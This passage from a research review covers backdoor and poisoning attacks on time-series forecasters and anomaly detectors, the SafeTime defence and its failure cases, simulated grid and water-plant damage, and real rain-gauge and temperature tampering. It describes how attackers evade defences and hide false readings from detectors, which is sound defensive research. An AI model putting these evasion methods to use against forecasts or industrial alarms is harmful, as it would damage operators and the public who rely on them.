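| Randomised smoothing | 77.6% | +1.4% | 53.7% | +1.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the poisoned data | 78.3% | +2.9% | 54.5% | +3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 55.2% | −6.0% | 48.2% | −0.3% |

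SafeTime cut the mean difference that the trigger makes to the success rate from 0.644 to 0.013 for BackTime and from 0.185 to 0.030 for TDBA. The largest remaining difference for any of the four attacks in these tests was 0.124, for IFBA on one architecture.

Obioma and colleagues also applied the triggers to models trained on clean data, a comparison missing from BackTime's original tests. BackTime's triggers had an effect of 0.115 on these models, so poisoning accounts for most of the 0.644 measured on poisoned models. TDBA's triggers had an effect of 0.207 on clean models, slightly more than on poisoned ones, so by this measure poisoning added nothing to their effect on average.

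Models trained with SafeTime responded to triggers even less than the clean models did, probably because they had been trained on many triggers followed by ordinary values and had learned to ignore the triggers.

The fall in ordinary error came mostly from the electricity data, where poisoning had greatly increased it. The average error there was 611 without a defence, 434 with SafeTime and 369 for models trained on clean data.

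### An attacker who runs the defence

In the strongest test, the attacker had SafeTime's code, settings and exact input, and could run SafeTime on each poisoned series before delivering it. The attacker varied the shape of every planted target but kept a shared shift, then redrew the targets in any channel that SafeTime flagged, for up to six rounds.

SafeTime still flagged 351 of the 352 attacked channels. The defence reduced the effects of the full attacks from between 0.61 and 0.95 to at most 0.015. Attacks in which the direction of the change depended on the history were only slightly more effective after the defence, with effects of at most 0.049.

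Attacking the channels at different times made some of them harder to find, but also reduced the attack's effect to below 0.05. Adding faint copies of the target to clean channels, to corrupt the estimates SafeTime uses for repair, raised the average success rate from 6.9% to at most 12.8%.

In the electricity data, one of the 96 channels was never flagged. An attacker who restored the other 95 to their clean values still kept a backdoor in that channel, with an effect of about 0.5 after the defence. This would be a poor result for an attacker trying to distort a whole region's forecast, but enough for one targeting a single customer.

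### False alarms and missing neighbours

On clean data, SafeTime flagged 16 of 1,177 channels, including eight of the 21 weather channels. Training on the replaced weather targets raised the error by 4.4% on average, although it rose by 37% for one architecture and fell by 13% for another. On the other four datasets, the average change was 0.2% or less. False alarms did far more harm when DEBA-MTS was used to attack the weather data. SafeTime found all six attacked channels but wrongly flagged nine others, and one forecaster's ordinary error tripled.

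SafeTime needs channels that carry much the same information. In the traffic and electricity data, the other channels typically explain 93% to 98% of a channel's variation. In the weather data, they explain less than 50% for four of the 21 channels, and SafeTime cannot rebuild those four well.

SafeTime also assumes that the attacker controls a minority of channels. When BackTime poisoned half of them, SafeTime usually still found at least 98.8% of the poisoned channels. In one electricity series, however, it found only one of 160, and the backdoor kept an effect of 0.949. SafeTime can therefore fail abruptly near the limit of its assumption.

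All five datasets have a daily cycle. A series of daily prices has no time of day to match, so each price would be compared with those on arbitrary other days, and a weekly or monthly pattern could be flagged as tampering.

SafeTime could not protect the factory if its meter were the only series. The test for repetition within one channel uses other channels to judge what is normal, and SafeTime also needs them to rebuild the targets. It would also miss a one-off event, because each test requires at least three suspicious moments. A single event usually has little effect on a neural forecaster, but one large false value can badly distort a least-squares model. SafeTime excludes extreme values before training, which would stop the crudest cases. Moderate false values with no trigger or repeated pattern call for robust estimators instead.

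### Denoising and smoothing

Some defences described as protection against poisoning deal with altered live inputs rather than altered training data. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) forecast hourly call volumes at 100 mobile base stations in Milan. A classifier flags input sequences that appear altered, and a denoiser, a network trained to recover the original values, cleans them. The forecaster is trained only on clean data, so the attack in this experiment happens at inference time.

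The classifier wrongly flagged 39% of clean sequences, but the squared error on clean data rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0190, which suggests that unnecessary cleaning did little harm. A forecaster trained on altered inputs, the standard alternative, had an error of 0.0509. The classifier and denoiser together also did better than this forecaster on altered data, except when the attacker had changed every sequence in the test. Ilbert and colleagues generated the alterations by attacking the plain forecaster, so the results do not cover an attacker who also plans for the defence.

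Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input and combines their forecasts. A small malicious change has less effect because the noise already covers changes of that size. Smoothing can limit how far altered inputs move a clean model's forecast, but it hardly affected the backdoors in the table above. Obioma and colleagues used the strongest setting that kept the ordinary error within 5% of the undefended level. Noise strong enough to hide a trigger would probably also hide the recent movements that the forecast depends on.

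### Guarantees for overlapping windows

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result by more than a stated amount. No such proof seems to be available for poisoned forecasters trained on overlapping windows. The guarantee for sliding windows mentioned earlier covers altered inputs to a fixed model, and the recovery theorems for dynamical systems cover linear models.

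The closest work is *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), which uses the arrival times of training samples. Its defence, temporal aggregation, has a proven guarantee that can hold no matter how many samples the attacker poisons. But it treats samples as separate and does not address a single value that appears in many windows.

Because training windows overlap, a few false values can undermine a certified defence. One way to certify a model is to divide the training examples into 51 groups, train a model on each, and use the median forecast. The median stays within the range of the clean models' forecasts as long as the attacker spoils no more than 25 models. With 12 steps of history and a horizon of 12, a false value enters 24 windows. If the defender assigns windows to groups at random, two false values can spoil 48 of the 51 models.

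Cutting the series into 51 consecutive blocks before making the windows avoids this, because each false value then affects only one model. The attacker would have to falsify values in 26 different blocks. But a year of hourly data then gives each model only about a week, or roughly 150 windows. The defence also works only against an attacker confined to part of the record. BackTime's usual rate of 3% of timestamps, spread evenly, would put about five events in every block and spoil all 51 models.

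## Evidence from simulated plants, power grids and real tampering

A false forecast does damage only when someone acts on it. The operator of an electricity network, for example, uses forecasts of demand and solar output to decide in advance how much power to buy and when to charge batteries. A few studies measure the damage an attack causes through decisions like these, nearly always in simulation. Evidence of real tampering comes from prosecutions and press reports, which deal with money and access but barely with models.

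### Forecast error and operating cost

Suppose a network operator buys tomorrow's electricity for $50 per megawatt-hour. On the day, it must cover any shortfall at $200 per megawatt-hour and can resell any surplus for only $40. If the forecast is 10 megawatt-hours too high, the operator loses $10 on each surplus megawatt-hour, or $100 in all. If the forecast is 10 too low, the operator pays an extra $150 for each missing megawatt-hour, or $1,500. The two forecasts have the same squared error, but the low one costs fifteen times as much.

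Timing matters too, because a shortfall during the evening peak usually costs more than one at 03:00. A small forecast error may cost nothing if it leaves a transformer setting unchanged, since the setting moves only in steps. An attack like BackTime, which is designed only to bring the forecast close to a fixed pattern, doesn't account for these differences in cost.

### A backdoor designed to raise costs

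Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, built a backdoor called GridTroj for distribution networks, the local grids that deliver power to homes and businesses. GridTroj chooses the time of day, the series and the false pattern that would do the most harm to the operator's plans. They tested it on simulations of four standard networks that had 13 to 123 connection points and included solar panels, batteries and electric vehicle chargers. The main forecaster was PatchTST, a neural network, and each forecast covered one day in 15-minute steps.

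In each simulated scenario, an optimiser used the forecast to choose a schedule. Chen and colleagues applied that schedule to the day's actual conditions and compared the result with that of the best schedule possible if those conditions had been known in advance. The table shows how much worse the forecast-based schedules performed, averaged over the four networks, with 200 scenarios for each network and task.

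| Task | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Buying and storing power | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Both, plus vehicle charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

The first row measures power lost in the wires plus penalties for bad voltages, so the 87.3% is not an increase in electricity bills. The second row is closest to an ordinary operating cost. In the combined task, the clean model's schedules were already 3.1% worse than the ideal, so the backdoor added about 25 percentage points. The total was 40% on the network with 33 connection points and 20% on the largest network.

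Voltages mostly stayed within limits, so the simulated damage was mainly waste and expense. In the voltage-control task, the share of voltages more than 5% from the nominal level rose from 0.12% with the clean model to 0.80% with GridTroj.

The comparison with BackTime confirms that forecast error is a poor guide to cost. In the combined task, GridTroj added about 1.75 times as much cost as BackTime. It also did about 1.74 times as much damage per unit of change in the forecast, so the two attacks changed the forecasts by nearly the same amount. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of GridTroj that plans around the task, its result fell from 27.8% to 17.7%, close to BackTime's.

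In one example on the 33-point network, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power. The schedule therefore left the batteries short of charge, and the operator had to buy power when prices were highest and cut back evening vehicle charging. The transformer and capacitor settings did not change. When the simulated operator could not restrict charging, the optimiser could not find a schedule that met all the limits. This suggests a possible safety problem, but the simulation did not show a blackout, and Chen and colleagues note that the outcome would depend on how a particular utility runs its network.

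### What the grid simulation leaves out

Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who does not know the forecaster's design, but in their experiments the attacker trains the forecaster and the trigger generator together, much as in BadTime. An attacker who could only supply false data might achieve less.

The clean model in the table also received clean inputs, so its results do not show how much harm the triggers would have done without poisoning. The study includes an attack that alters only live inputs, which resulted in 14.0% in the combined task. But that attack targeted an older type of neural network, so the gap between 14.0% and 27.8% reflects both the effect of poisoning and the difference between forecasters.

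Two general anomaly detectors were no better than guessing at detecting GridTroj's poisoned data. Simple physical checks caught some of the other attacks, because BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced data showing solar power at night. The tests did not include defences designed for backdoors, such as TimeGuard. The simulated operator also had to keep to the vehicle-charging plan and some equipment settings chosen the day before. A real operator who saw clouds when sun had been forecast might revise more of the plan.

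### Earlier attacks on power forecasts

Researchers had linked false forecasts to operating costs several years earlier, at first without poisoning. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) altered the temperature data fed to a demand forecaster, but not the model itself. In their simulated power system, small alterations added little cost, mostly for starting extra generators. Larger ones sometimes led the operator to choose a completely different set of generators, and on some days the added cost was four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. If the added cost is a daily total, it is about a fifth of a normal day's cost.

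Forecasts that are too low can be more serious. In a simulated 70-day test, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 days (27%) under one version of the attack and 22 days (31%) under another.

A 2022 study of power-system inertia, a grid's resistance to sudden changes in frequency, then used poisoning to target costs. According to Chen and colleagues, that attack scaled the values to be forecast by a fixed factor in a random half of the training samples and relied on the forecaster being a linear regression. When they ran it on their own networks, the result in the combined task was 16.6%, slightly below BackTime's. The poisoned regression also forecast badly on clean inputs, which would make the attack easier to notice. On the 33-point network, its squared error was more than twice that of the clean neural model, although some of that error comes from using a simpler forecaster.

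### Poisoning the alarm at a water plant

An attacker may want to silence an alarm rather than distort a forecast. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) studied a neural network that learns the normal behaviour of a plant's sensors and raises an alarm when readings depart from it for long enough. The operator regularly retrains the network, using only data that raised no alarm. An attacker who controls a sensor can therefore move its readings gradually towards a planned false value, as with the simpler detectors that Kloft and Laskov analysed.

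The data came from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. Its operators recorded 51 sensor readings and equipment states every second for seven days of normal operation and four days of staged attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven of those attacks, all of which falsified a water-level reading to make a tank overflow or run dry. They looked for poisoned data that would stop the detector from flagging each one.

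They tried two methods. One moves directly from normal readings towards the planned false ones in the largest steps that don't trigger an alarm. The other calculates how each change would affect the retrained network. The table shows how many of the seven attacks each method hid.

| Readings in each sequence | Direct steps | Calculated steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 |
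| 30 | 6 | 4 |

Longer sequences made attacks harder. Overlap between sequences spreads false values through a forecaster's training set, but in this detector it also means that one false reading affects several predictions and must be consistent with all of them to avoid an alarm. For one attack, the direct method needed two poisoned samples with sequences of two readings and 19 with sequences of 30.

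The alarm threshold mattered just as much. Kravchik and colleagues set it at 0.2 for most of the tests, on a scale where normal readings span a range of 1. At that setting, two attacks that changed the water level gradually needed only one or two poisoned samples. With a threshold of 0.1, one of them succeeded only against the shortest sequences. The threshold could have been as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data, so the detector in most of the tests was much less sensitive than it could have been.

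Kravchik and colleagues applied changes like those in the staged attacks to recordings of normal operation, so no real tank overflowed. They did this because they had no access to the plant and did not know the true water levels during the attacks. They also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector and could compromise any backup sensors, and no human operator was watching the plant.

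Recordings also leave out the controller's response to the poisoning. A plant's controller would receive the same false readings as the detector and would open valves or start pumps in response, which would change the true readings that followed. The attacker would have to allow for those changes throughout the poisoning. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* by adding a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process. They report that poisoning a system under active control proved difficult in the simulation. Digge and colleagues did destabilise a simulated reactor, but their attacker had rewritten almost the whole record of its states.

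### Rain gauges in Colorado

The best-documented case of real tampering involves rainfall records. Two farmers in southeastern Colorado, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud federal crop insurance. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado), members of the conspiracy blocked or damaged rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 so that the gauges recorded too little rain. Esch was sentenced to two months in prison and Jagers to six. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims. Those claims remain allegations except where the men admitted them in their guilty pleas.

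The guilty pleas establish that the farmers falsified the series, and the public insurance formula shows how the false values led to payments. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Pasture, Rangeland, Forage* explains that the programme estimates rainfall for each square of a grid from nearby stations, then compares it with the normal amount for the same months. It pays every insured farmer in the square when rainfall is low enough, whether or not the grass grew.

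Suppose the normal total for two months is 3 inches and a policy pays out below 80% of that, or 2.4 inches. If 2.7 inches fall, the farmer should get nothing, but the policy pays if tampering lowers the estimate by a fifth, to 2.16 inches. Each estimate draws on several stations, so blocking one gauge may not be enough, which may be why the conspirators targeted so many. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports more than a dozen repair requests across two states and about $3 million in payouts by the end of June 2017. Other farmers in the same squares may have received money without knowing why.

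No public record shows that the false readings changed a learned model. The closest thing to a learned model here is the normal, which the USDA Risk Management Agency (2024) calculates from records going back to 1948. If the normal is a simple average of about 70 years and the false total in the example stayed in the record, that total would lower the normal by about 0.25% and make future payouts very slightly less likely. Neither the prosecutors nor The Colorado Sun reports whether anyone corrected the stored values.

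Weather staff noticed the problem because storms passed over gauges that recorded no rain. Runs of zeros are common in dry regions, so the rainfall series alone might not have looked suspicious. Even after seeing the damaged gauges, staff at first suspected faulty equipment. They worked out the cause only when insurance investigators contacted them about suspicious claims.

### A temperature spike in Paris

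The second case is still only a suspicion. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle Airport's weather station jumped unexpectedly by 4°C on the evening of April 6, 2026, and by 5°C on the evening of April 15. On April 15, it had fallen from a peak of 18.8°C to 16.9°C before rising to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

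Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass about 18°C on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike.

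Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a police complaint. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, quotes a Météo-France statement describing the matter as tampering with an automated data processing system. The reports, all from April 2026, describe an investigation but no charges, and do not establish who was responsible or how it happened.

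The bets were settled on the daily maximum temperature, which was unusually easy to exploit because a single high reading decides it, giving it a breakdown point close to zero. If the spike lasted half an hour, it would have raised the day's average temperature by only about 0.1°C. Polymarket responded by switching to a different airport's station but kept the same rule. A median across several stations would be much harder to falsify.

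Airports also use these readings to choose runways and calculate take-offs, so the same false value could have affected decisions unrelated to betting, though there is no report that it did.

| | Colorado rain gauges | Paris temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone falsify the series? | Yes, by guilty plea | Suspected, under investigation |
| Did a formula use it? | Yes, to set insurance payments | Yes, to settle bets |
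| Did it change a learned model? | Not established | Not established |

The public cases confirmed here are real examples of false time series causing losses, but none establishes the third fact, so none is a confirmed example of data poisoning.

### Why field records reveal so little about training

Known cases are a poor sample of all tampering. Colorado's gauges had visible damage, and a jump of 5°C in 12 minutes is easy to see on a chart. Someone who moved a thermometer's readings by half a degree over several months would leave neither clue. Prosecutions also leave out conduct that investigators suspect but can't charge. A former farmhand told the government that the rain-gauge fraud had gone on since at least 2010, but the charges cover only one year. The Colorado Sun reports that time limits on prosecution prevented the government from pursuing the earlier years. The farmhand had taken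 part in the scheme and later extorted money from Esch, so that account needs caution.

Motive and access are much easier to document. An insurance claim or a bet can be traced to a person, a date and an amount, and a damaged gauge has a location. A prosecutor who can show that someone falsified a record and collected the money does not need to ask whether that record later entered a training set.

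Both schemes also involved a published rule and a quick payment, so the perpetrators could work out in advance what a false reading would be worth. Poisoning a learned model is less predictable, because the attacker has to wait for someone to retrain it and may not know which data the training will include. This may partly explain why the known cases involve simple formulas, but poisoning of a model would also be harder to discover.

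To find such an effect, a model's owner would have to retrain it on corrected data and compare the two versions. Colorado would be a reasonable place to try this, since investigators know which gauges the conspirators damaged and roughly when. A company with a rainfall model trained on those stations could treat the affected months as missing, retrain the model, and see whether it forecasts more rain for the area.
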